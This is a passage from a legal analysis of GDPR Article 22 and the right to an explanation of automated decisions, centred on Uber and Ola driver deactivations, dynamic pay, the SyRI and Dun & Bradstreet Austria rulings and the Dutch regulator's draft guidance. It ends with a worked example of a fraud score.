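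The ruling also changes the purpose of human review. If a platform's score counts as a decision, the platform may use it only under one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must also provide for human intervention as a safeguard. An employee who speaks to the driver at that stage is providing this required safeguard, and her involvement does not take the score outside Article 22.

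### Does it count if software only picks the people to review?

Many organisations say that their software only selects cases for people to examine. A Dutch court considered such a system three years before the Uber appeal. The government had used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine data from different agencies and produce risk reports on people who seemed worth investigating for fraud, including welfare fraud. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, mainly because the legislation provided too little information about how the system worked.

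The claimants also argued under Article 22 of the GDPR that submitting a risk report was itself a decision about the person concerned. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court agreed that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, although it had no legal effect. The court did not decide whether the rest of the definition in Article 22 was met, since it could decide the case under Article 8. The ruling therefore supports the view that selection can affect someone seriously enough for Article 22, but it leaves open whether selection is a solely automated decision.

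There are good reasons to say that it is. The software determines which drivers have to defend themselves, and no human looks at the drivers it passes over. An unfair selection can harm drivers even if the reviewers are equally careful with everyone. Suppose the software flags 20 drivers in one group of 1,000 honest drivers and 40 in another group of the same size. If reviewers wrongly confirm one flag in ten, they will dismiss two honest drivers from the first group and four from the second, so the selection doubles the second group's risk of wrongful dismissal.

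On the other hand, the SCHUFA test covers a score that someone relies on to establish, implement or terminate a contract, and a flag that only opens a file is not used for any of these purposes. If every automatic selection counted as a decision, a platform would need an exception under Article 22(2) just to send a suspicious case to a human, which regulators generally want it to do. Banks that flag unusual payments for review would face the same problem. Many of the people they flag never notice, because an employee looks at the file, finds an innocent explanation and closes it.

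Whether a human review counts therefore depends heavily on what happens between the flag and the review. Uber could block a driver's account as soon as its software flagged possible fraud. The driver then lost income before anyone had opened his file, and a careful review three days later could not undo the days he had already been blocked. The CNIL reports that the AP classed such temporary blocks as automated decisions when it fined Uber in 2026. A platform has a much stronger claim that its software only selects cases for review if it lets drivers keep working in the meantime and its reviewers regularly clear them.

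A flag can also stay on record after the review. In the SyRI case, the court took into account that the authorities entered risk reports in a register. If a platform keeps an old flag on file and adds it to the driver's next fraud score, he may be penalized for a suspicion that a human has already rejected.

### What can a quick review achieve?

Platforms have to handle many suspicious accounts, and most probably do not need a long investigation. If two phones in different cities use the same driver account at the same time, an analyst may be able to tell within minutes whether someone is sharing it. Delay can also cause harm, because an impostor who is still driving may put passengers at risk, and a fraudster who keeps his account can continue taking money from the platform or from honest drivers.

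Uber has consistently said that it employs people to do this work. An undated advertisement on The Muse for a *Risk and Compliance Specialist* in Uber's Kraków office describes "complex manual case by case reviews" of the accounts of drivers and other earners. The specialist also handles appeals and reports patterns to investigators. This supports Uber's claim that its reviewers have real duties, but advertisements present jobs favorably, and this one does not show what happened to the three drivers who won in Amsterdam.

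A reviewer can agree with the software almost every time without being the rubber stamp that critics often suspect. Suppose a platform flags 1,000 accounts, of which 950 are fraudulent. A perfect reviewer would confirm those 950 and clear the 50 honest drivers, so she would agree with the software 95 per cent of the time. A reviewer who cleared 50 accounts at random would agree just as often, but on average he would clear only two or three honest drivers, along with 47 or 48 fraudsters. The rate of agreement alone therefore cannot show whether a reviewer is catching the software's mistakes.

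A platform whose reviewers usually agree with the software can therefore defend that record if it has other evidence that they find the software's mistakes. It could show why reviewers cleared certain drivers, or ask a second person to judge a sample of cases without seeing the software's conclusion. The Amsterdam ruling does not exclude this defence, since the court asked for examples and figures but set no minimum number of reversals.

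The SCHUFA test is harder to reconcile with this argument. In the loan cases, the near-perfect match between low scores and refusals helped show that banks relied on the score. The same match could arise at a platform whose software is very accurate and whose reviewers reach their own conclusions from the trip records. Those reviewers would have decided the same way without the score, so it would be strange to say that they "draw strongly" on it. But because a driver can see only the pattern and the platform knows what its reviewers looked at, it seems reasonable to expect the platform to explain the match.

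Quick reviews are easier to defend if the platform gives reviewers more time for doubtful cases, which software can often identify by estimating how certain it is. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines such arrangements under the United Kingdom's new test of "meaningful human involvement". It warns that reviewers may exercise real judgement on uncertain predictions but give confident ones "only rubber-stamp approval". Software can be confident and wrong, for example if an honest driver's faulty phone reports the same false location every day. That driver's case would be among those that get the least attention.

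After the AP fined Uber in 2026, Uber replied that most suspensions are short, that a human takes part in every permanent deactivation and that drivers can appeal, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M*. IO+ expects the case to help define the line between real review and rubber-stamping. It may do less than that, because the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations it objected to, according to the CNIL. If a court accepts that finding, it won't need to decide how good a reviewer has to be.

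A platform's general description of its review process can also hide large differences between cases. Uber accused all four drivers in Amsterdam of fraud and described one procedure for reviewing such accusations. The court still examined whether a human had really intervened in each driver's case, and it reached a different answer for the one driver Uber had spoken to.

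## Is setting pay or assigning rides a decision that workers can challenge?

In the fraud cases, Uber argued that employees had reviewed the suspected fraud its software flagged. It can't make that argument about pay and matching, because software sets the fare and picks the driver in the seconds before an offer appears on the driver's phone. The dispute here is over Article 22's other condition, that the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect.

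A single fare rarely affects a driver significantly. If the software pays him 50 pence less for each of 60 trips a week, he may not notice, but over 48 working weeks he loses £1,440. Lost rides are harder to spot because he can't see the trips that the app offered to other drivers. A court would need a reason to add these decisions up, but if it looks at each one separately, Article 22 never applies to him, however much he loses in a year.

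### Adding up the fares

According to the compliance firm ComplyCloud, the Amsterdam district court found no such effect in matching or pricing in 2021, although it accepted that Uber's "batched matching" system, which pairs groups of passengers with groups of drivers, made automated decisions. Only one of the drivers had worked under upfront pricing, in which Uber fixes the fare before the trip, so the court held that the others could not ask about it.

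The Court of Appeal took a different view on 4 April 2023. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes a translation of the passage on pricing. The judges considered the system "taken as a whole" and noted that Uber applied it to every passenger drivers carried. They therefore concluded that the fares were "successive decisions, each with financial consequences that determine the income they can earn".

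On this reasoning, no single fare has to have a significant effect on its own. If an employer's software cut someone's salary by £120 a month, few people would doubt that the effect was significant, and the driver in the example loses the same amount, 50 pence at a time. One can object that Article 22 refers to "a decision", in the singular, and that almost anything becomes significant if you add up enough of it. A supermarket that changes its prices by algorithm may also take a little more from the same customer every week. But she can shop elsewhere and doesn't depend on the supermarket for her income, whereas a driver's fares on the app are all set by one company's software and together make up his pay.

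The argument applies to assigning rides at least as well as to setting fares, because a driver earns nothing from a trip he isn't assigned. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said after the rulings that the court had found several processes to be automated decisions under Article 22, including assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers. The table compares the two rounds.

| System | District court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
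|---|---|---|
| Uber's matching | Automated, but no significant effect | Article 22 applies |
| Uber's upfront pricing | No significant effect shown | Article 22 applies |
| Uber's driver ratings | Not an Article 22 decision | Article 22 applies |
| Ola's fraud probability score | Profiling, but not an Article 22 decision | Article 22 applies |
| Ola's earnings profile | Profile data only; no duty to explain the logic | Ola must explain its use in automated decisions |
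| Ola's deductions | Article 22 applies | The drivers had already won this point |

Uber's use of ratings can harm drivers, even though ratings look like the weakest basis for a challenge because passengers award them and a low number does not itself reduce a driver's pay. The 2021 judgment on employment status, in an English translation published by the trade union FNV (2021), records that Uber could exclude a driver whose average fell below 4.5 out of 5. Ola's earnings profile similarly affected bonuses and the allocation of work, and the court held that the fraud probability score by itself significantly affected a driver.

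Metikoš writes that the court granted most of what the drivers in the three cases had asked for. It turned down one driver, the man Uber had interviewed before deactivating his account.

Because the court read the duty to explain narrowly, the drivers had to show that each system's decisions affected them significantly. According to Metikoš, the judges accepted that the Dutch text of Article 15(1)(h) could literally include partly automated decisions, but thought the English and French versions supported the narrower meaning. He finds those versions just as ambiguous. If he is right, a driver could ask how matching works without first proving how it affects his income.

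The drivers won information about these systems and, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a right to meaningful human review if they object to a decision. The court did not order Uber to change anyone's pay. Because the drivers had asked for information, the court could rule for them without deciding whether one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) allowed Uber to make such decisions. The access case against Uber had only six claimants, and Uber stressed that the rulings concerned "a few specific drivers" from the UK, deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

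### What 1.5 million trips show about pay

By the time of the appeal rulings, Uber was already changing how it paid drivers in the UK. It had paid by time and distance and kept a fixed percentage of the passenger's fare, first 20 per cent and later 25. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pay in London. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently, so Uber's share differs from trip to trip. The calculation uses the pick-up and drop-off points, the time of day, the probability of a cancellation, and other factors Uber has not disclosed. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

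In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) pooled records from 258 UK drivers to find out what the change did to pay. Worker Info Exchange had obtained the records through access requests made for the drivers, who volunteered the data. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, and 15 drivers helped the Oxford researchers choose what to measure. Uber's reply for each driver typically contained 40 to 45 files, with no number to link a payment to a trip, so the researchers matched the two by their timestamps. They could not calculate Uber's share for the year from February 2022 because the field that had held the passenger's fare no longer contained it.

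Drivers' hourly pay depends on which working time is counted. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping the passenger off. The UK Employment Tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting for an offer. Adjusted for inflation, average hourly pay fell from £37.01 in the year before dynamic pay to £35.91 in the year after it by Uber's definition (3 per cent), and from £22.20 to £19.06 by the tribunal's (14 per cent). The difference between the two drops comes from unpaid waiting. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for the next job than they did with passengers in the car. These pay figures do not deduct fuel, insurance or repairs.

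Some of the drivers in the sample joined after the change, so Binns and colleagues also looked at the 114 drivers with records for both years. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 drivers earning less than before and 21 earning more. Earnings fell in the full sample too, but the researchers describe this £1.45 drop as the larger one, which is hard to reconcile with the £3.14 fall they report for the full sample. Perhaps they did not adjust the two sets of figures for inflation in the same way.

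An Uber spokesman said that the company's very high share of the fare on some trips was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the rate had been stable for years. The data partly support him, since Uber's mean share stayed at 25 per cent, but the median rose from 25 to 29 per cent. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

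Uber's average percentage per trip can also stay stable while its share of total fares rises. Suppose Uber keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare. The average of the two percentages is 25, but Uber has kept £17 out of £50, or 34 per cent. Binns and colleagues found a pattern of this kind, with Uber taking a higher percentage of more expensive trips. After paying the driver but before its other costs, Uber kept an average of £11.70 from each hour of a driver's work, up from £8.47. The earlier figure covers a period that began in January 2020 and so includes the pandemic, which makes the comparison less reliable. Uber's share may also appear lower in the weekly figures it now shows drivers than in the researchers' calculations, because Uber subtracts passenger discounts and outside charges such as London's congestion fee.

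Drivers told Binns and colleagues that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each trip, then used them to predict the next year's pay. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022. A model trained on 2022 scored minus 54 for 2023, far worse than guessing the average. The next year the score was back up to 0.89. Pay under the new system therefore follows a pattern that a computer can learn from thousands of pooled trips, but a driver who has only his own trips and his memory would need much longer to learn it.

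The study's 258 volunteers are a tiny part of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. They had also signed up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber, so they may be more likely than other drivers to have had problems with it. The researchers say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pay on hourly earnings. Hourly pay would also have fallen if Uber had kept the old formula and recruited many more drivers, because drivers would have waited longer for work. The study also does not establish that Uber pays a driver less because of his past behaviour. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept somewhat more of their offers, but the difference was small, and accepting more offers may just mean less waiting.

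These limits matter less for a claim under Article 22 than for a compensation claim. To show that a pay system significantly affects him under Article 22, a driver needs to show that it largely determines his income, not that his income fell. To get compensation, he has to prove that he suffered a loss and that it resulted from what the company did wrong.

### The claim for 241,000 drivers

The foundation WIE International filed the 2026 collective claim against Uber at the Amsterdam district court, with compensation as one of its aims. According to Richardson's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026), the claim covers the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania. The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (2026) reports that it concerns about 241,000 drivers and could run into billions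 of euros. The proposed group includes anyone who has completed at least one trip as a driver in those countries since 1 December 2020.

The court's public register contains a summary of the claim, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* ("Extract from a summons in a collective action"). The foundation makes three groups of allegations:

- Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides through solely automated decisions, and none of the exceptions to Article 22 covers this.
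- Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a valid legal basis and without telling drivers enough about it.
- From August 2021 to November 2023, Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without the safeguards that the GDPR requires.

The first group of claims builds on the Court of Appeal's 2023 decision. The drivers in that case wanted to know how pricing and matching worked, but WIE International wants the court to declare both unlawful and order Uber to stop. The second group does not depend on Article 22, so the foundation could win on it even if Uber's pay decisions turned out to be lawful. In these claims, the foundation asks the court to make Uber destroy the personal data it has used for its pay and matching models. The foundation also seeks damages for lost income and for the stress of what it calls permanent surveillance at work, as well as the money Uber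 gained from the data.

WIE International commissioned the economic consultancy Oxera to make a preliminary estimate of the lost income, again using trip data from access requests. Oxera found that 66.7 per cent of the UK drivers in its data had lost income, and that those drivers lost an average of £5,337 a year. News reports have shortened this to a loss of about £5,300 for affected drivers, which is easy to misread as the average for all drivers. If the remaining third broke even, the average loss across all the UK drivers in the data would be about £3,560, and if some of them gained, it would be lower. In the Dutch data, 48 per cent of drivers had lost hourly income, with an average loss of €7,508 a year, so more than half were no worse off. The claim could still succeed, but these figures make it difficult to argue that dynamic pay harmed drivers as a group, and the court may have to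 find a way to identify the drivers who lost income.

Uber said in September that it had not yet seen the claim but "categorically" rejected the allegations. Drivers had told reporters that the app offered the same job to different people at different rates. They also said it paid less for a return journey after a long trip, because the software predicted they would not want to drive home empty. "It knows you need the job," said Mohammed Shirwa, who drives in Rotterdam. Uber replied that it uses real-time information about the trip, such as its length and destination. It said it does not adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour or use a driver's history of accepting or rejecting trips to personalise pay.

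The claimants can quote Uber's own chief executive against the company's denial. On a call with investors about the results for the end of 2023, Dara Khosrowshahi spoke of "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences" or on patterns in their behaviour. This may be compatible with the denial, which, as reported, is about price. A company could offer every driver the same £9 for a trip and still use their past behaviour to decide which of them see the offer. But the claim is also about allocation, and Khosrowshahi's remark is better evidence on that than on price.

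The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these points by early December 2026, so they remain allegations and denials. The only judicial findings on Uber's pricing and matching under Article 22 are from 2021 and 2023.

### Is per-trip pricing "necessary"?

If the court agrees that Article 22 covers pay, Uber's best defence is probably the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. Passengers want a price before they book, and drivers want to know their pay before they accept. Both expect an answer within seconds at any hour, and no team of employees could provide that in thousands of places at once. The regulators' guidelines accept that volume can sometimes justify automation. Uber adds that flexible pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips. A fixed rate per mile may leave a passenger in a distant suburb without a car, because the driver would have to return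 without a passenger or pay.

This is a strong argument for using software but a weaker one for using this particular software, because the same guidelines require proof that no less intrusive method would work as well. For years Uber ran the same service in the UK on a formula of time and distance. Computers applied that formula too, but a driver could check the result, and it did not require a prediction about anybody. Uber could pay extra for trips to the suburbs by publishing a supplement, and it would have to show why that doesn't work well enough. Uber also says that pay does not depend on the individual driver. If that is true, the system is less intrusive and easier to defend. But if Uber doesn't need to profile drivers to price a trip, it can hardly claim that any profiling discovered later was necessary.

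The contract exception in Article 22(2) is also narrower than companies tend to assume. WageIndicator's summary of the 2023 Ola ruling quotes a privacy policy, apparently Ola's, that permits automated decisions when they are "necessary for the provision of our services" or for a contract. Of these two grounds, Article 22(2) includes only the contract. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person it affects, in this case the driver, so improving the service for passengers is not enough. Uber can fairly reply that drivers need passengers for their contracts to be of any use.

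If the court accepts necessity anyway, Uber would still owe drivers the Article 22(3) safeguards, including the right to contest a fare. One driver recalled to the Oxford researchers that when he questioned a fare, Uber replied, "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it". That reply would no longer be enough. Uber could not have a person check every fare, which is a reason to automate the first decision but not the review, because drivers would dispute far fewer fares than they receive. Since the damage builds up over months, a useful review would also have to cover a run of fares, and a driver can hardly identify a suspicious run without knowing what the passengers paid.

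### Does it matter that a driver can refuse a trip?

The reply to this driver contains the best argument against applying Article 22 to pay at all. Drivers see the pay and the destination before they accept a ride. A driver who takes an offer of £9 has made his own decision, and one could say that the software's offer was only a proposal. On this view, he is like any self-employed person whose customer offers too little. He can refuse, wait for a better offer or open a rival app. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave weight to this freedom in January 2026, when it counted the ability to turn down rides among the reasons for treating some Uber drivers as self-employed.

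The weakness of the argument is that refusing a trip costs money. If the £9 trip takes half an hour, it pays £18 an hour. A driver who refuses it, waits 15 minutes without pay and then gets a half-hour trip for £12 earns £12 in 45 minutes, or £16 an hour, so he would have done better to accept the first offer. Such waits are common. For 2020 to 2024, Binns and colleagues put average pay at £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, which implies that drivers spent nearly half of their logged-in time waiting. The next offer also comes from the same software, so a driver can reject any one price but can't reject the way Uber sets prices unless he leaves. Some drivers can switch to another app more easily than others, so the effect may differ between a driver with three apps open and one who relies on Uber for his rent.

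In 2023 the Court of Appeal found a considerable effect based on the passengers whom drivers had carried. The drivers had accepted all of those trips, so acceptance did not prevent the finding. Tapping a button to take a £9 fare is also not the explicit consent that Article 22(2) allows as a separate exception, because the driver agrees to the price without knowing how the software calculated it.

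Drivers may also be less free to refuse rides than the app suggests, though the evidence on this is thin. The 2021 employment judgment records that Uber could block a driver who cancelled more than 20 per cent of his rides, but that rule covered only trips he had already accepted, not offers he turned down. At the Oxford workshop, one driver described a vaguer pressure. After rejecting two offers in a row and getting no more, he would wonder whether the system was ignoring him and take the next one "whether it suits me or not". He had no way to find out whether there were simply no passengers nearby.

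Drivers' freedom to refuse trips is no reason to exempt matching from challenge, because a driver cannot refuse a trip that the software never offered him. If Uber's system passed him over for good airport runs all month, he would have nothing to accept or decline and no message to complain about. To challenge this, he would need to know which trips he had been in line for and why they went to someone else.

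## How much must a company explain, and can it plead trade secrets?

Once a driver has shown that Article 22 covers a decision, the company must give him "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR does not define the phrase. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required more than a line in a privacy statement about location data and cancellations, but less than the whole formula. The CJEU gave a fuller answer in February 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

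### Factors, weights and reasons

According to Metikoš, the Amsterdam court required Uber and Ola to tell drivers which factors they had considered in a decision and, at an aggregate level, how much each one weighed. The information also had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision.

Both requirements echo the regulators' 2017 guidelines, which left it unclear whether a company has to explain the individual decision. Metikoš thinks the court arguably did require such an explanation. That seems the better reading, since a driver can't understand the reasons for a decision from averages alone.

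Uber and Ola wanted to withhold this information altogether. They argued that the workings of their fraud detection were a trade secret and that disclosing them would help people get round it, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a set of London barristers, one of whom advised the drivers' lawyer.

Dutch law lets a company refuse an access request if refusing is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights and freedoms of others. The court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since the companies could explain part of how their algorithms worked and still protect their secrets. It also weighed the companies' interests against the harm that unexplained automated dismissals do to workers.

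Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) summarises this as a finding that trade secrets cannot justify withholding information relevant to explaining a decision. That slightly overstates the ruling. The court rejected a total refusal to disclose, but it assumed in its reasoning that the companies would withhold some information.

The court was stricter about who could have an explanation at all, since it limited the right to solely automated decisions. It relied on the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which covers "automated decision-making, including profiling, referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". The judges reasoned that the reference to Article 22 had to limit "automated decision-making" as well as "profiling", because Article 22(4) does not mention profiling.

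Metikoš replies that Article 22(4) does not mention solely automated decisions either, and that the title of Article 22 covers profiling. The court also relied on the regulators' guidelines, which confirm the right for solely automated decisions, but he points out that they do not rule it out for other decisions. He concedes that the court's reading is understandable because the text is unclear, but he hopes that the wider reading, which the Austrian regulator adopted in 2020, will prevail.

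The best argument for the narrow reading is that the explanation exists to help people use their rights under Article 22(3), which apply only to solely automated decisions. The CJEU described the explanation's purpose similarly in 2025. But the court was asked about decisions within Article 22(1) and ruled only on those, so the disagreement between Amsterdam and Vienna remains open.

### The €10 phone contract

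The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her too great a risk for €10 a month. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) describes how long she then spent trying to find out why.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, pleading a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The court found that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at the score.

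That judgment was final, but Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out what exactly it could order the company to do. It appointed an expert, who thought that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that the company had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
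- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example an age bracket.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation against other cases. The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check, because the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the phone company received an assessment that rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

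The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK won her final judgment. It held that a person can require a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a particular result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access.

The CJEU started with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the official language versions of the GDPR. Some versions stress that the information should be useful or relevant, others that it should be important, and the English and German words can also suggest that it should be easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary. Like the scholars who derived a right to explanation from the right to contest, it then reasoned that people need the information mainly so that they can give their view of a decision and contest it.

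The CJEU concluded from this that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system works and the result it produced. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued in 2017 that the article covered only the system's general functioning. Metikoš (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg* ("Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation"), considers their position refuted. They were right that recital 71 is not binding, but this no longer matters much, because the CJEU found the right in a binding article and used the recital to interpret that article.

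A company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation, because neither is concise or intelligible enough for the person who receives it. The CJEU held that a system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. The court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the person must at least be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

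The CJEU suggested, as one option, that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. CK might learn, for example, that the operator would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could understand that without algebra and check whether the company had her address history right.

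CK is therefore entitled to only part of what the expert listed. She can get the data and the credit profile through her ordinary right of access. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain how it reached the unfavourable result when the score it had sent her was so good. But the CJEU did not require the company to give her the formula, and it did not endorse the list of comparison scores.

This last point worries Metikoš because a formula may mean nothing to most customers, but a computer scientist could use it to find faults in the system. *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) adds that companies now write and select their own explanations, although they have an interest in avoiding blame. He concludes that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one.

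That is too harsh as a statement of the law. A company that describes a procedure it did not use has not explained the one it "actually applied", and the CJEU told Dun & Bradstreet to account for the contradiction in its results. His point is stronger in practice. CK could tell something was wrong because a company had refused her a €10 contract although her file showed excellent credit. But someone given a false explanation that fits the outcome has nothing to compare it with.

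### Who decides what is a secret?

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a legislature cannot settle every conflict between access and secrecy in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

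A platform can therefore no longer settle the matter by telling a driver that its fraud rules are confidential. It has to show the rules to someone who can check whether they are really secret and whether an honest summary would reveal them. Data protection authorities' staff are bound by professional secrecy under Article 54 of the GDPR, so the rules do not stop being secret just because the platform submits them.

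The procedure may also delay explanations. Metikoš notes that companies often plead trade secrets against a request for an explanation but rarely succeed, and Uber, Ola and X (formerly Twitter) all failed. The Advocate General in the Austrian case thought an explanation was very unlikely to harm others' rights, since it only describes how a system works. Metikoš therefore fears that companies will send weak claims to overburdened authorities and courts mainly to gain time, and that only the most patient people will get an answer.

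This is a serious problem for a driver without income. He may already have waited up to three months for a reply to his access request, and the CJEU set no deadline for weighing the trade secrets. It also did not say whether the company must submit the information as soon as it refuses a request or only once the driver complains. Even before this ruling, though, a company could delay by refusing and waiting for a lawsuit, as Dun & Bradstreet did. The new procedure at least lets someone independent review the disputed information.

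This procedure applies only if the company pleads secrecy or other people's privacy. A company that gives a plausible but misleading explanation and claims no secrets does not have to submit anything under it. An authority can still demand the underlying information under its general investigative powers, but it first needs a reason to use them.

### The Dutch regulator's two kinds of explanation

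In April 2026 the AP published draft guidance on how organisations should explain solely automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the AP distinguishes a general explanation from a specific one. An organisation must offer the general explanation to everyone, usually before making a decision. It covers the categories of personal data the system may use and the aggregate weight of the factors.

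The specific explanation is for a person who asks about a decision in their own case. It includes the data used as factors, their weights in that decision, and intermediate steps such as a score or a risk category. The organisation must also explain how the data led to the result. This removes most of the ambiguity in the Amsterdam standard, because aggregate weights would belong to the general explanation and a driver could ask for the reasons in their own case.

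The AP cites a Finnish case that shows what a specific explanation can reveal. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) recounts how a man asked why a lender had automatically turned him down and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He would hardly have learned this from a general statement that the lender considered sex and language among other factors.

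The AP also wants organisations to write clearly. It cites a 2024 Amsterdam judgment in which the court found words such as "may" and "possibly" too vague for an explanation. A privacy statement that a platform "may use" location data to detect fraud would be too vague, because it leaves unclear whether the platform actually used the data.

The draft's strictest requirements concern complex models. Some techniques estimate how much each factor contributed to a result, and others generate counterfactuals, but the AP warns that organisations may need to add information to both. It sees no technique yet that adequately explains the decisions of the most opaque models. An organisation must therefore determine whether it will be able to explain a model's decisions before it starts using the model. A large language model's own account of its decision does not count as an explanation, because the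 model cannot inspect its own parameters.

Here the AP's position comes close to that of Metikoš, who argues in *A Procedural Sedative* for simpler models in high-stakes decisions. He points out that researchers can sometimes derive several contradictory explanations from the same complex model. If courts follow the AP, the duty to explain would limit which software a platform may use to block drivers or set their pay. A complex model may well catch more fraud and lead to fewer false accusations, as a platform could object, but a wrongly accused driver would find it much harder to show the mistake.

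The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026). The AP promised publication "later this year" in *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, an announcement for a workshop that month, but no final version appears to have come out by early December. The final text will show companies what the AP expects of them, but it will not bind courts.

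### What could a driver do with each piece of information?

Suppose a platform rates each driver from 0 to 1 on three factors. Location mismatches, where the phone's position does not fit the trip, have a weight of 0.5. Cancellations have a weight of 0.3, and sharing a device with a blocked account has a weight of 0.2. The software multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the results, and automatically blocks anyone who scores 0.6 or more.

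One driver has ratings of 0.6 for location, 0.5 for cancellations and 1 for the shared device. His score is:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.65

The software blocks him, but the device match is an error. He bought his phone second-hand from a driver whose account the platform had blocked, and the software treated the phone as shared. With the correct rating of 0 for that factor, he would have scored 0.45 and kept his account. Each row of the table adds one piece of information to those above it.

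| The platform tells him | What he learns | What he can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The three factors | The block had to do with location, cancellations or his phone | Whether the platform may use these factors; otherwise he can only deny everything |
| Their weights | Location counts most | Whether the weights are reasonable |
| His own ratings | The software believes he shares a device | The device rating, with the receipt for his phone |
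| The counterfactual for the device | Without the match he would have scored 0.45 | The block itself, because the error decided the outcome |

With only the list of factors, the driver has to guess which ones counted against him. He knows he shares his phone with nobody, so he will probably assume that this factor did not apply to him. He may use his one letter to the platform to explain why he cancelled some trips in March.

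Knowing the weights could make things worse. If location counts for half the score, he would sensibly start there and might spend days comparing GPS records with his trips. If the platform also gives him the threshold, he can calculate that cancellations and the device add at most 0.5 together, so location must have contributed something. This inference is correct, but it draws his attention further from the mistake. A company that read the Amsterdam standard narrowly, as a duty to disclose factors and aggregate weights, could tell him nothing more.

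With his own ratings, he can see a 1 where he expected a 0 and ask the platform to correct it under Article 16. But the platform could still mislead him without saying anything false. In the AP's model of a clear explanation, a lender tells an applicant which factor had the most impact on the refusal. A platform that followed this model would name location, which added 0.30 to the score, rather than the error, which added 0.20.

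The counterfactual shows that the driver would not have been blocked without the device match. If he has the weights, his ratings and the threshold, he can work this out himself with a calculator. With a model of several hundred factors, he would have to rely on the platform to do it.

The platform would then have to choose which counterfactual to give. It could truthfully tell this driver that with a location rating of 0.4 he would have scored 0.55 and avoided the block. It could also tell him that a cancellation rating of 0.3 would have lowered his score to 0.59. The CJEU suggested giving this kind of information, but both statements imply that the driver should change his behaviour, even though it is the platform's record that needs to change. This illustrates Metikoš's complaint that companies select their own explanations. A platform could largely avoid the problem by giving a counterfactual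 for each factor that could have changed the result by itself.

The driver also needs the facts behind the rating. To show that he bought the phone after the other account was blocked, he has to know when the software recorded the match and for which phone. If the platform objects that this information concerns another driver, it could leave out that driver's name and still disclose the date and the phone model. If it refuses to disclose even those, the CJEU's procedure requires it to submit the information to an authority or a court.

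### Would explanations help fraudsters?

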